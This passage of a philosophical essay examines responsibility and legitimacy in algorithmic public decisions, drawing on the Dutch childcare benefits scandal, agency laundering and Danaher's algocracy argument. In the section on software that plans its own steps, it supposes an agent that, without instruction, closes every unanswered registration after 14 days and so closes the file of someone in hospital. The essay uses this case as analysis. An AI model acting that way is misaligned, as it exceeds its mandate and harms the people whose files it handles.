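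A child can avoid a hot stove because she understands burns or because her parents told her to. Ferreira calls the first knowing conformity and the second mere conformity, and both keep her from getting burnt. Similarly, a bank manager may not be able to explain why an algorithm put a small business in a certain risk category, but if the categories are right often enough, the bank still lends to businesses that repay. People who acted only on reasons they could reconstruct themselves would achieve much less.

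A caseworker who can't explain why the bookkeeper scored 0.62 is therefore in a familiar position, and her ignorance alone doesn't make the score inappropriate. But the argument depends on the process achieving its purpose, and Ferreira thinks only its outcomes can show that it does. The Fribourg predictions were so poor that a division of labour relying on them would have had little merit.

Ferreira also accepts that conformity alone isn't enough where the purpose includes understanding, as in education and perhaps in legal judgment. Poland's rules, which a court read as requiring a flexible assessment of each person, look like such a case. People also can't question an inscrutable algorithm about its reasons, whereas they could in principle question a doctor.

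Ferreira also concedes that people who follow guidance without understanding it are bad at judging new cases. A bank manager might notice that good customer reviews count in an applicant's favour without knowing how much, and then trust a well-reviewed business that the other factors count against. This matters for step 3, the claim that an official can depart from the score, because a caseworker in that position is free to override the model but would have trouble knowing when she should.

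A person who follows a model's recommendation is not acting together with the model. Ferreira compares this to going gardening if the sun is out, which involves no joint commitment with the weather. The machine has no plans of the kind that joint action requires, and the person often understands too little of what it does to coordinate with it. A caseworker and a score both contribute to the result, but they don't share an intention the way two caseworkers who agree on a plan do.

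### Organisations as agents

The claim that only people have intentions also faces a challenge that has nothing to do with software. The philosopher Christian List argues that some organisations are agents in their own right. For List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, an intentional agent must have:

- states that represent how things are, which work like beliefs;
- states that represent how it would like things to be, which work like desires or goals;
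- the capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

Economists and political scientists can't explain what firms and states do without attributing beliefs and goals to them, and List takes this as a provisional reason to think that firms and states really have them. Cooperation alone doesn't make a group an agent, since workers on strike act together but remain separate agents.

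Suppose an agency grants a benefit if a claimant meets three conditions, and three officials vote on each condition. One official thinks the claimant meets only the first and second, another only the first and third, and another only the second and third. Each condition gets two votes out of three, so the agency finds that the claimant meets all of them and pays the benefit, although each official alone would have refused it. List uses formal results about this kind of voting to argue that a group can hold a view that none of its members holds.

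An employment service can meet his conditions. Its records and estimates work like beliefs, its legal duties and budget targets work like goals, and its plans and refusals are its acts. The jobseeker model meets at most the first condition, because it represents people's prospects but has no goals and doesn't act. On this reading the model is part of how the service forms its beliefs, rather than a second agent beside it. This fits the bookkeeper's case better than the triad does, since the service can have an aim even where the ministry and the caseworkers have different ones.

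Not everyone accepts that groups can be agents. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts the group-agent account with one that draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research, in which individuals intentionally synchronise what they do. Philosophers also disagree about groups that include AI. The programme for the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025) began with David Storrs-Fox's talk "Can a Mixed Human-AI Group Agent be Blameworthy?"

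### Software that plans its own steps

The claim that only people have intentions is easy to defend for employment scores, which don't plan anything. It's harder to defend for software agents, which break a goal into steps, carry them out and revise the plan if a step fails. Suppose an employment service tells an agent to clear a backlog of 5,000 incomplete registrations. The agent writes to everyone for the missing documents, gets few answers and, without being told to, closes every file that has had no reply for 14 days.

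This agent seems to meet all of List's conditions, since it keeps track of the files, pursues a goal and acts. List holds that systems above some threshold of autonomy are new agents, distinct from their designers and operators, while those below it may be only advanced tools.

Johnson and Verdicchio use "intention" to mean a mental state and argue that software only computes, so speaking of its intentions is a metaphor. They admit that they have no decisive evidence against the view that a computation could be a mental state. Kropp and Renner add that neuroscientists wouldn't necessarily accept such a sharp distinction between computations and mental states.

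Schrape expands Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's three levels of agency into five. He separates the ability to generate new courses of action from the ability to choose among given ones, and adds the ability to transfer experience from one area of life to another. In March 2025 he thought that chatbots might be capable of intentional action to some extent, though only in particular kinds of interaction. Software agents have become much more capable since then, so that assessment is dated, but his levels are still useful. For example, the agent that invented the 14-day rule generated a new course of action, which a model that only produces scores can't do.

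Intention in Johnson and Verdicchio's sense doesn't depend on what a system can do, so better performance won't settle whether an agent has it. For a public body, it matters more whether the software chooses means that no person considered. Managers at the service intended a shorter backlog, but none of them intended to close the file of someone who was in hospital and couldn't reply. Even if only people have intentions, the person in hospital couldn't learn from this who decided to close the file.

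Kropp and Renner make the narrower and more defensible claim that certain actors authorise the introduction of an AI system, and that the AI itself is not one of them. This is true of every system described so far, including the imagined one. But people can authorise a system without knowing what it will do.

### Shared agency without anyone in charge

Rammert's account implies that people and machines can decide together without people being in charge, so defenders of public algorithms who move easily from shared decisions to human control need a further argument. He describes two ways to organise a mixed group. In a hierarchy, each part has a fixed task and follows general rules. In what he calls framed interactivity, loosely connected parts adapt to one another within a common frame. Agency is distributed in both, but only a hierarchy has somebody at the top. He writes that users of advanced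 technology are neither its masters nor its slaves, so observers have to judge who is in control case by case.

Even a group made up mostly of people may have nobody directing it. Rammert draws on the psychologist Edwin Hutchins, who watched a navigation team manoeuvre a warship into San Diego harbour after its nautical system was damaged. Some of the crew took bearings, and others drew lines, calculated or corrected the data. Every member had intentions, but the crew reached a stable division of work by trial and adjustment, without planning it or arranging it in a hierarchy.

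People who say that humans are in charge of these decisions need a test of control, just as critics who say that the model drives outcomes need a measure of its influence. One possible test of control is whether the decisions would have been different if the person supposedly in charge had wanted something else.

By this test, Kentucky's legislature had considerable control over bail decisions, Poland's ministry over the mix of profiles, and Swiss caseworkers in 2005 over the choice of programmes. People were in charge in all three places, but at different levels of the system.

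In the Dutch organisations that Nouws studied, policy departments and developers could each leave a choice to the other without noticing. When that happened, nobody was steering the policy, even though everyone involved had intentions of their own.

A score can also have a strong influence on decisions while people keep firm control over them. The bookkeeper got a place on her course once the ministry paid for more places. If her caseworker always follows the recommendation, the score has a great deal of influence and the ministry has a great deal of control, but the caseworker has almost none. A critic therefore can't conclude from the score's influence in that office that nobody is in charge. Nor can the ministry use the fact that it sets the threshold as evidence that the caseworker makes a difference.

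## Who is responsible for a decision produced jointly

A caseworker, a ministry and a contractor may all have contributed to refusing the bookkeeper a place on her course. If the refusal was a mistake, the caseworker can blame the score, the contractor can blame the ministry's instructions, and the ministry can blame the caseworker, who was free to override the score. Knowing who controlled the decision helps, but it doesn't settle who owes her an answer.

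The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a ship's captain who gets drunk and wrecks the ship. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) use this example in *The Responsibilities of Agents* to set out three conditions for moral responsibility. The captain had a role that included keeping the ship safe, helped cause the wreck by drinking, and had the capacity to be responsible, which includes access to the relevant facts. Others may fairly ask anyone who meets all three conditions to explain their reasons. Machines are not morally responsible in this sense. Rubel and colleagues think an autopilot that steers a ship to safety might impress us, but that it would make no sense to respect or admire it.

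### Four ways for responsibility to go astray

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard, even in principle, to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. The problem is older than computers, but linked databases make it worse. *Dismantling Digital Cages* (Nouws, Janssen and Dobbe, 2022) recounts the case of a woman whose car the authorities had registered incorrectly. The error left her with large tax debts at several public bodies, and she couldn't find out who had made it or who could correct it.

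In 2004, Andreas Matthias described a responsibility gap, in which there is no responsible person to identify. He argued that a machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or control, and that it would then be unfair to hold either of them responsible. The idea has been very influential, and FAU's *Beyond Responsibility*, the programme of a 2026 workshop in Erlangen, lists similar gaps that philosophers have since proposed, such as gaps in retribution, achievement and authorship.

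Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame despite having little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. A Polish clerk who accepted a wrong profile after a five-minute interview might be in this position. Green objects that oversight rules give cover to doubtful tools, and an agency could use such rules to set up a moral crumple zone in advance.

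Rubel and colleagues define agency laundering as using a tool or process to avoid answering for one's own choice. Just as a criminal launders illegal cash by mixing it with the income of a legal business, an official can obscure a choice by mixing it into a procedure.

### The conditions for agency laundering

On their definition, an agent launders agency if:

1. the agent is morally responsible for some matter;
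2. the agent gives another process, person or body a causal part in it;
3. the agent suggests, openly or not, that this process or body has qualities such as neutrality or reliability;
4. this obscures how much the agent contributed;
5. as a result, the agent fails to account adequately for what happened.

Responsibility can be laundered without software. Suppose the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do it alone. To avoid a quarrel, the head launders the decision by giving it to a committee chosen because its members want the same thing, then telling objectors that the committee decided. Appointing an ordinary committee out of a commitment to democratic government would not be laundering, even if the head could predict the vote. The head would then owe colleagues only an explanation of why a committee was deciding, and the explanation given would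 be true. Honest delegation, which no large agency could work without, therefore differs from laundering in the truth of the explanation.

Rubel and colleagues' main public-sector case is the Houston school district, which used EVAAS, a statistical system that rates teachers by their pupils' test results, to dismiss teachers. Each score depended on all the others, so checking one meant recalculating everything, which was too expensive. The district defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. They reply that even a reliable measure of progress wouldn't justify the dismissals, because it doesn't show how much the teacher contributed. In 2014 the American Statistical Association pointed out that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on such test scores. The district was responsible for its staff, used EVAAS in dismissing them, and vouched for its reliability. It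 told the teachers that they were ineffective, which the scores couldn't establish, and never justified its choice to judge them this way.

Rubel and colleagues think the Wisconsin Supreme Court showed in the Loomis case how a court can avoid agency laundering, by making clear that the judge remains responsible for the sentence. But a judge who is wrong about how much the risk score influenced her would give an inaccurate account in good faith, and their definition of laundering doesn't clearly cover that case.

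### What the Dutch risk model did

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a good test of these ideas because official bodies have investigated it several times. Since 2005 the state has paid parents an allowance towards childcare. The Tax and Customs Administration pays it and recovers overpayments, while the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment is responsible for the policy. Parents with the lowest incomes receive the most, so they generally also faced the largest repayment demands.

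From 2013 the tax administration used a self-learning model that scored each month's applications on dozens of indicators. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the data protection authority's decision to fine the finance minister, an employee checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand each month. From at least March 2016 to October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch, and being a foreigner could raise the score in combination with other indicators. The authority found this discriminatory because many foreigners were entitled to the allowance and the tax administration could have used a more exact indicator that combined nationality with lawful residence.

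The model can't explain the whole scandal. At 100 applications a month, it would have sent 8,400 for checking from 2013 to 2019. Between 2012 and 2019, officials decided that 25,000 to 35,000 people had acted with malice or gross negligence, mostly over childcare allowance. Even if every check had led to that label, officials must have found most of these people in other ways. Staff also ran their own searches. In 2014, for example, they requested data on everyone of Ghanaian nationality who had recently applied for a benefit, and 6,074 of these people had applied for childcare allowance.

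### What people did

*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives committee of inquiry, sets out the human decisions, which began before the model existed. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and is the highest administrative court, recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, in effect because it wanted an agency that paid so many benefits to run like a machine. Parliament passed the law without the clause.

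In 2009 the tax administration asked the government's lawyer, the State Advocate, whether it could cancel a parent's whole allowance if the parent hadn't paid the required personal contribution. The lawyer recommended judging each case on its merits and saw room for a partial reduction, but called the strict reading "arguable". The administration chose the strict reading and later applied it to administrative errors such as a missing signature. A parent who had received €10,000 but failed to pay €500 of her own contribution would have to repay the full €10,000. In late 2014 the administration's officials proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contribution, but the other ministry's officials opposed changing the law and the proposal went no further.

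After a Bulgarian gang's benefit fraud came to light in 2013, politicians demanded a harder line. The tax administration received €25 million for extra checks and had to recover that sum every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits. A new anti-fraud team investigated childcare organisations, and officials stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents without first assessing them individually. They did so even in the CAF 11 case, where they had concluded there was no evidence of fraud at the organisation. Senior officials discussed the approach as "80% wrong/20% correct", but the committee found no figures to support the ratio.

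Parents whom officials accused of malice or gross negligence couldn't get a repayment plan based on their income. A parent who owed €10,000 would have had to pay about €417 a month for two years, and the state could seize her car or force the sale of her home if she missed payments. A later check of a random sample of these accusations found that 94 per cent were unjustified by the standards of 2020.

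The courts could have stopped this, but the Council of State upheld the strict reading of the law until October 2019. Ministers had received warnings about the size of the demands. Frans Weekers, the state secretary for finance until early 2014, testified that he hadn't known officials stopped parents' allowances en masse. When members of parliament asked Lodewijk Asscher, the minister of social affairs, about parents who faced high demands, he referred them to the finance ministry.

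### Who answered for the scandal

A government minister quit over the scandal in 2019, The Independent reported. Mark Rutte's whole government resigned in January 2021, but he also led the next one.

The data protection authority's €2.75 million fine consisted of €750,000 for keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities and €1 million each for using nationality in the risk model and in fraud investigations. The authority then imposed another €3.7 million over a fraud blacklist of 270,000 people, according to AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). The EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022) lists breaches of the rules on accuracy, security and storage, among others. Both fines fell on the finance minister as the person legally in charge of the data. They penalised an office, were paid with public money, and did not establish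 which officials had chosen to use nationality.

A second inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives held all three branches of government responsible in its 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (roughly "Blind to people and the law"). The committee also criticised members of parliament and journalists for pushing for a tough policy. It recommended making the government legally accountable for discriminatory acts and warned that the patterns behind the scandal persisted.

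By December 2019, 280 of the 287 parents in the CAF 11 case had received compensation, but many other parents waited much longer. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple who were still trying to get their children back from foster care. The national statistics office counted 2,090 children of affected parents who had been taken into care, while the justice department counted 3,058, according to Dutch News' *Children of benefit scandal parents still pay the price* (2025).

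### Testing the four ideas on the scandal

The problem of many hands describes the ministries well. One made the policy and another carried it out, and the committee concluded that none of the leading politicians and officials had taken responsibility for the whole affair. But the committee could still establish who had done what, and it listed occasions over fifteen years when ministers or senior officials could have decided differently. To do this, it demanded internal documents and questioned witnesses under oath. Parents most needed to know who was responsible, but they had none of these powers, so it was harder for them to find out.

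A responsibility gap is harder to detect here. The model learned from past applications, so perhaps nobody could have explained why it gave a particular family a high score. But the tax administration had added the nationality indicator because of what its staff found in earlier checks, and the finance minister admitted that it had no proper justification. Tracing the model back to the people who built and commissioned it, as Johnson and Verdicchio's triad suggests, leads to a choice somebody could have avoided.

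Ministers' ignorance is a better candidate for a responsibility gap, though machine learning didn't cause it. Weekers and his successor, Eric Wiebes, complained that a "layer of loam" in the tax administration kept information from reaching them. A minister who couldn't have known about the practices would lack the access to facts that responsibility requires. This excuse is weak here, because supervising an agency includes finding out what it does, and ministers had received letters and memos about the demands but, as the committee noted, didn't ask probing questions.

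The moral crumple zone fits the parents better than the caseworkers, if we extend it beyond the operators Elish had in mind. The caseworkers were nearest the system, but the best-known consequences fell on ministers, and the first inquiry's remit excluded lower-ranking officials. The 2024 committee found that the legislature had made citizens responsible for the risks of complicated rules and had treated their mistakes as fraud. Parents had little control over the system, and for years they took the blame for its failures.

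Whether the tax administration laundered its agency depends on which tool we consider. In July 2017 its director-general wrongly told the data protection authority that nationality wasn't used to select applicants for extra checks, and the administration didn't correct this until April 2019. The authority held that such statements had obstructed its investigation. The statement concealed part of how the model worked without passing responsibility to the model, whereas Houston passed responsibility to EVAAS. Concealment also prevents people from demanding an explanation, but it doesn't use the model as an intermediary.

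The strict reading of the law is a closer match. The administration chose it, defended it in court to obtain a precedent, and then treated the rulings as settling the matter. In December 2012 officials advised Weekers to approve full recovery on the grounds that no other legal option remained, although the administration had chosen between two options three years earlier. The administration now explained the policy partly by citing the Council of State, whose authority obscured the administration's own role.

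However, an agency may legitimately ask a court whether its reading of the law is correct, and the administration couldn't choose its judges in the way the head of department chose the committee. But the administration kept presenting its own choice as a legal necessity, and that counts against it. The committee's findings support this description of the administration's conduct but don't establish its motive, so the charge of laundering is plausible but unproven.

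### Why sharing responsibility need not divide it

Optimists about shared agency argue that responsibility, unlike a debt, isn't a fixed quantity. When one person pays part of a shared debt, the others owe less. But if two lifeguards ignore a drowning swimmer whom either could have saved, the presence of one doesn't halve the other's responsibility.

Rubel and colleagues' conditions support this view because they apply to each person separately. Whether someone had a relevant role, helped cause the outcome and had the necessary capacity doesn't depend on how many other people also meet the conditions. When Rubel and colleagues discuss anti-Semitic advertising categories on Facebook, they accept that the users who supplied those categories did wrong, but say this tells us little about the company's own responsibility.

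In the Dutch case, several bodies could each have prevented much of the harm. A hardship clause, the State Advocate's milder reading or a court that insisted on proportionality would have spared many parents from repaying a whole year's allowance. So the legislature can't reduce its responsibility by pointing to the courts, nor can the courts by pointing to the tax administration. But someone who followed an instruction usually deserves less blame than the director who gave it, even if both have to explain themselves.

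The optimistic argument shows that several people can be fully responsible for one outcome, but not that at least one person must be. Suppose a designer chooses a model's indicators without knowing how harshly the agency recovers debts, a legislator approves the recovery rules without knowing about the model, and a caseworker knows little about either. If the harm comes from the combination and none of them could have foreseen it, each lacks access to the relevant facts. To rule out cases where no one is responsible, somebody must have the duty to find out how the parts work together. In the Netherlands, several ministers each had part of that duty, and none acted as though they had all of it. An agency can avoid this by assigning the whole duty to one person, who then can't plead ignorance of what they were supposed to check.

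People may also act as though there were a fixed amount of blame to share, even if there isn't. The Kentucky judges became more lenient when the legislature's recommendation gave them reputational cover. Public statements that everyone is responsible can have a similar effect, because no particular person then has to give reasons.

Some philosophers separate responsibility from blame. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI*, draws on Iris Marion Young, who argued that people who contribute to an unjust social process share a responsibility to change it, whether or not they are guilty of anything. This idea applies to officials who joined the Dutch tax administration after 2019. They didn't choose the strict reading, but they can still be responsible for getting compensation to parents quickly. Blame still matters, since parents also want to know who decided to treat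 them as fraudsters.

### Elden's three conditions

Elden has recently argued that under some forms of algorithmic governance responsibility doesn't arise. If so, it is a mistake to look for responsibility that somebody has hidden or shifted. The argument rests on three conditions for responsibility. Roughly, there must be a distinct decision (discreteness), it must be somebody's decision (authorship), and other people must be able to see and question it (publicness).

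The Dutch recoveries largely met these conditions. Parents received demands for money from an identifiable body that had chosen its policy, and they could appeal, though usually without success, so the scandal can't refute Elden. A harder case would be an employment office whose software re-ranks every jobseeker each night and offers courses to whoever is at the top in the morning. The bookkeeper might stay in the middle of the list for months without anyone refusing her. If the software also adjusts its own weights, nobody chose her position, and if the office keeps the list secret, she has nothing to challenge.

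Discreteness seems the easiest condition to reject. Rubel and colleagues hold that responsible people must be able to account for omissions as well as actions. Dutch legislators could have amended the law at any time between 2005 and 2019, and the committee criticised them for not doing so, although they never decided on a single day to leave it alone. Similarly, managers could answer for leaving the bookkeeper without help for months.

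Whether a joint decision has an author depends largely on which decision is meant. Nobody decided that the bookkeeper should be 140th on a particular night, but somebody decided to rank jobseekers nightly, to let the weights change, and not to review people who never reached the top. Elden could reply that designing a procedure isn't the same as deciding what it does to the bookkeeper. That reply is strong where nobody could have foreseen the effect, which is the gap Matthias describes. It is much weaker if the office could have counted how many people waited for months without an offer.

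Publicness seems necessary for holding people responsible, but not for their being responsible. Otherwise, the Dutch tax administration would have become responsible for using nationality only when the regulator and the public found out, and an agency could escape responsibility by keeping secrets. Elden could avoid this result by requiring only that others could in principle discover and question what happened. But the secret ranking meets that weaker condition, since a court or a journalist might uncover it.

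*Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility* (Heilbrunn, 2026) takes the more moderate view that algorithmic governance reconfigures responsibility without eliminating it. Elden's conditions remain useful as a list of what the bookkeeper needs to get an answer. The office could meet all three by writing to her after three months to say that it hasn't selected her, naming the official in charge of the ranking, and publishing how the ranking works. Managers who set up the system without these steps have therefore made a choice, and she can ask them for their reasons.

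## Whether human involvement makes algorithmic decisions legitimate

The bookkeeper might still object that the employment office has no right to treat her this way, even if it named the official in charge of its ranking and answered all her letters. Her objection concerns legitimacy, an authority's right to make decisions that bind other people. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, or with qualities such as fairness, accuracy and efficiency. A private company might rank jobseekers accurately, cheaply and with public approval, but that wouldn't entitle it to decide who gets public money.

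### Danaher's argument about algocracy

John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) makes the best-known argument that algorithms can undermine a government's legitimacy. Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit what the people in the system can do. An office can be an algocracy even if a caseworker signs every decision, so pointing to the signature doesn't answer the argument.

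Danaher sets aside the worry that governments collect data secretly. His concern is opacity, meaning that people can't follow how the systems work. The argument has two premises, which can be named after their subjects:

- *Legitimacy premise:* Legitimate public decisions need procedures that people can take part in and understand.
- *Erosion premise:* Growing reliance on algorithmic systems reduces people's chances of doing either.

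He concludes that this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Philosophers disagree about the legitimacy premise. Some judge a procedure only by its results, others only by how it treats people. Danaher thinks both matter. Judging only by results could justify a court's cruelty to a witness whenever it led to a more accurate verdict, while judging only by treatment could justify a respectful process that regularly led to terrible decisions.

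Danaher models his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's objection to epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund argues that even if some people are better at identifying good policies, it doesn't follow that they should rule, because a government must be able to justify its procedures in terms that the people under them can understand. Danaher thinks a government makes a similar mistake when it defers to an algorithm because the algorithm gets better results.

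He thinks citizens need more than the general idea, though he doesn't expect them to read code. Taxpayers, for example, must be able to examine and criticise the factors that software uses to pick out likely tax evaders, not just know that it does so, because a state that coerces people without giving them this chance fails to treat them as moral equals.

Danaher gives three reasons for the erosion premise. Companies and governments keep many systems secret. Machine learning produces rules that even the programmers may be unable to explain. And agencies build new software on top of old software, until no person can follow the whole. One illustration is an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space, so unrelated products share a shelf. Workers know this saves space, but they can't find anything without the software.

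Danaher thinks human review doesn't solve the problem. A reviewer can't check a system that nobody can interpret, and if experts can interpret it, citizens and courts have to take their word, which brings back epistocracy. He also considers giving every citizen a personal AI assistant, but expects that people would have to trust whoever built it and might end up deferring to it. Such assistants are now easy to get. One could help the bookkeeper understand a published rule and draft an appeal, but it couldn't explain a ranking whose workings the office keeps secret.

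Danaher thinks algorithms could help understaffed tax authorities a great deal and might be less biased than officials, and he doesn't recommend that governments abandon them. But he concludes, rather pessimistically, that governments may be giving up human control and understanding for better results.

### Which premise the socio-technical reply denies

Defenders of the socio-technical account can accept the legitimacy premise, but they deny the erosion premise. They argue that people still take part in every stage, because civil servants choose what the model predicts, agencies set the thresholds, and caseworkers can depart from the scores.

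But the legitimacy premise concerns the people whom the decisions affect, so officials' participation can't substitute for theirs. The bookkeeper didn't choose the target or the threshold, and she can't override her own score. Poland's ministry brought clerks into the design of its profiling tool, but the jobseekers who answered its questions couldn't see the list of possible answers.

A defender might reply that citizens take part through the politicians they elect. This argument works well for Kentucky, where the legislature wrote the bail recommendation into a public law that voters could blame it for, but badly for Poland, where the ministry kept its formula secret from parliament.

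Officials who can't explain a score may still satisfy the legitimacy premise, depending on their reasons for the decision. If a caseworker refuses the bookkeeper a course because she already has the qualification it leads to, the caseworker can explain this without mentioning the score. But if the office has 100 places and the bookkeeper ranked 150th, the caseworker can explain the limit on places and the rule that gives them to the highest scores, but not why the bookkeeper scored 0.62. Danaher wants the bookkeeper to be able to examine the factors behind her score, so this explanation is incomplete. Ferreira's point that people reasonably act on advice they can't check may excuse the caseworker, but it doesn't give the bookkeeper a reason for her score.

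The gap is wider when a contractor runs the system. *The contractual vacuum* argues that administrative law assumes a decision-maker who holds the records and reasons that a court would need to review. Outsourcing AI can leave them outside the public body, although the body remains formally responsible. The article also discusses a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. The District Court of The Hague held that it violated the right to private life because the interference was not transparent or foreseeable enough.

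The premise that algorithms erode legitimacy doesn't hold for every algorithm, though. Any jobseeker could have followed Poland's points system if the ministry had published the formula, and example weights were published even for Austria's more complicated model. Much of the opacity in Poland was therefore a choice, which supports the socio-technical account's claim that people control these systems. It also means the ministry could have avoided the loss of legitimacy.

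### Comparing algorithms with real officials

Some philosophers reply to Danaher by weakening the legitimacy premise. They treat legitimacy as a matter of degree, so a decision people can't understand is less legitimate, but not necessarily illegitimate. The government then has to show that what it gains is worth the loss of legitimacy.

They add that human decisions are also hard to understand. Research on sentencing and bail has found that the reasons judges give are unreliable guides to what influenced them. In some studies, judges said they had weighed many factors when they had mostly followed the prosecutor. If an opaque model makes such a judge more accurate, the defendant may lose little from its use. But these philosophers admit that learning how a system works takes time and money, and that the people it assesses most often may have the least of both. Other voters have little reason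 to learn about a system they don't expect to be subject to.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity undermines legitimacy because it leads to breaches of the public's rights and of the duties that rulers owe them, not because it is wrong in itself. Because algorithms don't seem to have such duties, Volkov concludes that the standards for human governments don't apply to algorithmic rulers with the same force, and that critics of algorithmic rule need a new basis for their objection.

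This reply helps defenders of public algorithms less than it seems to. If people really do make the decisions, as the socio-technical account claims, then the duties of human decision-makers apply in full. A ministry that says its officials are in charge can't also ask to be held to the lower standard that might suit a machine.

### Why bureaucracy is the better comparison

The reply about judges compares an algorithm with one person's mind. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reject that comparison in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* because institutions rarely leave important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to one person's discretion. Bureaucracies make these decisions using rules, records and several people in defined roles, partly because individuals are inconsistent and biased. So a fair test compares the model with the whole procedure it replaces or changes.

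One reply to the claim that people are black boxes too draws on a point from the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg. Institutions require officials to give reasons because human minds are inscrutable, without expecting a perfect account of what went on inside them. If a judge gives a poor reason for jailing a defendant, a lawyer can attack it and a higher court can reject it, even if the judge's real motive was something else. A score without reasons gives the lawyer much less to attack.

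Bureaucratic rules are meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. A decision can be arbitrary because an official applies a rule inconsistently, or because the rule itself has no good basis. If a coach picks runners by the colour of their shoes, the choice is arbitrary even if the coach never makes an exception. Software removes most inconsistency, but it can still apply a baseless rule to everyone.

### Three kinds of automation

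Barocas and colleagues distinguish three things that an agency may automate, each with its own risks. One is the agency's existing written rules. The main questions then are whether the software matches the rules and whether anyone can consider facts that the software has no field for. In one American system for deciding how much home care a sick person needed, an assessor recorded that someone had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. An official with discretion could easily have corrected this.

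An agency may instead train software to imitate decisions that people used to make by judgement. A program that marks essays, for example, learns from teachers' marks, and might match them quite well by rewarding sophisticated vocabulary without checking whether the argument makes sense. The agency therefore has to ask whether the old judgements were good and whether the software reaches similar results for acceptable reasons. Canada's visa software raises some of these questions, since it learns partly from officers' past decisions.

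An agency may also predict an outcome and base a rule on the prediction, as Austria did with jobseekers. It then has to ask whether the outcome matches its goal. An American healthcare system chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. Treatment had cost less for Black patients than for equally sick white patients, so the software underestimated how much Black patients would benefit. Most people who discuss the case assume that the designers chose a bad substitute for medical need. Barocas and colleagues note that the managers may have wanted to cut costs, in which case the goal itself was the problem.

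Accuracy also matters more when a prediction is the whole justification for a rule. The models that agencies use typically score between 0.7 and 0.8 on AUC, a standard measure of accuracy. This means that if one person who will have the outcome and one who won't are picked at random, the model gives the first a higher score 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Nobody has established how accurate a model must be before a government may use it for decisions such as separating a child from its parents. An accurate model may also rely on things that people can't change, such as the bookkeeper's age, which leaves them no way to earn a better result.

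A caseworker can address some of these problems better than others. She can hear about a fact the form left out, and she may notice that software has misjudged an essay or a visa file. But if the office is predicting the wrong outcome, she can override the score to help one client, and the office will still pursue the wrong goal for everyone else.

### Reasons that people could accept

An agency that gives reasons also has to know what kind of reason is good enough. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) describes accountability as a duty to justify one's conduct to somebody who can impose a penalty if the justification is inadequate. A bank might justify refusing a loan by citing the past success of its machine learning method, and the customer might distrust that method. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank's standards always prevail, but if the customer's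 always do, anyone can block even an accurate and responsible system.

Binns's solution is public reason, the idea in political philosophy that a government must justify its rules by principles that all reasonable citizens could accept. A government can't justify a law to atheists by appealing to Catholic doctrine, even if the doctrine is true. Similarly, an agency would have to defend its model by shared principles, such as equal opportunity, and by widely accepted standards of evidence.

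The same limit applies to complaints. Suppose landlords used to favour tenants of one religion, and a rental agency removes this bias from its scoring system. A tenant of that religion who now finds it harder to get a flat can't reasonably demand the old advantage back.

Binns thinks the opacity problem is often exaggerated. Many systems use fairly simple models, and researchers can sometimes explain a complex model's output without tracing all its calculations. Sometimes a system's purpose matters more than its mechanics. If an agency can say only that a neural network produced a decision, citizens may conclude that the agency has failed to justify it.

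Austria's model illustrates the limits of public reason. The "harsh reality" of the labour market may be a fair reason to believe the model's lower scores for women, but the employment service also needed a principle to justify giving less help to a woman with poor prospects. Reasonable citizens might accept the principle of saving money for people whom courses help more, but they might also accept the principle of helping the worst-off first. Public reason would exclude a justification based on contempt for women, but it probably can't choose between these two principles.

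Pamuk makes a related objection in *Beyond Transparency*, arguing that Binns leaves too little room for politics because citizens merely receive justifications that meet a standard beyond dispute. Pamuk wants officials to defend the whole system in public, including its purpose, the outcome it predicts, and who gains and loses from it. Citizens could then reject the defence and hold the officials responsible, even if the officials' reasons were partisan.

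Explaining individual scores isn't enough for this. Pamuk imagines a child protection system that tells parents what they must change to get their child back, such as moving house or giving up alcohol. The advice shows them how to reach their goal, but it also gives the state power over their private lives, and they can't question whether it makes sense. A letter telling the bookkeeper how to raise her score would have the same weakness on a smaller scale. It might help her get a place next year, but it wouldn't explain why the office pays for only 100 places.

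Publishing technical details doesn't remove the need for experts. Pamuk argues that officials often don't understand the systems they use, so they hire outside specialists to interpret them, often from the companies that built those systems. Citizens then depend on unelected specialists, much as Danaher feared.

### Designing algorithmic bureaucracies

Arvind Narayanan's *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) makes the fullest case for the socio-technical view. Narayanan, who wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning with Barocas and Hardt, describes that work as a long exercise in disillusionment. He agrees with Selbst and colleagues that nobody can judge fairness from the algorithm alone, and argues that a decade of research on fair algorithms has prevented little harm.

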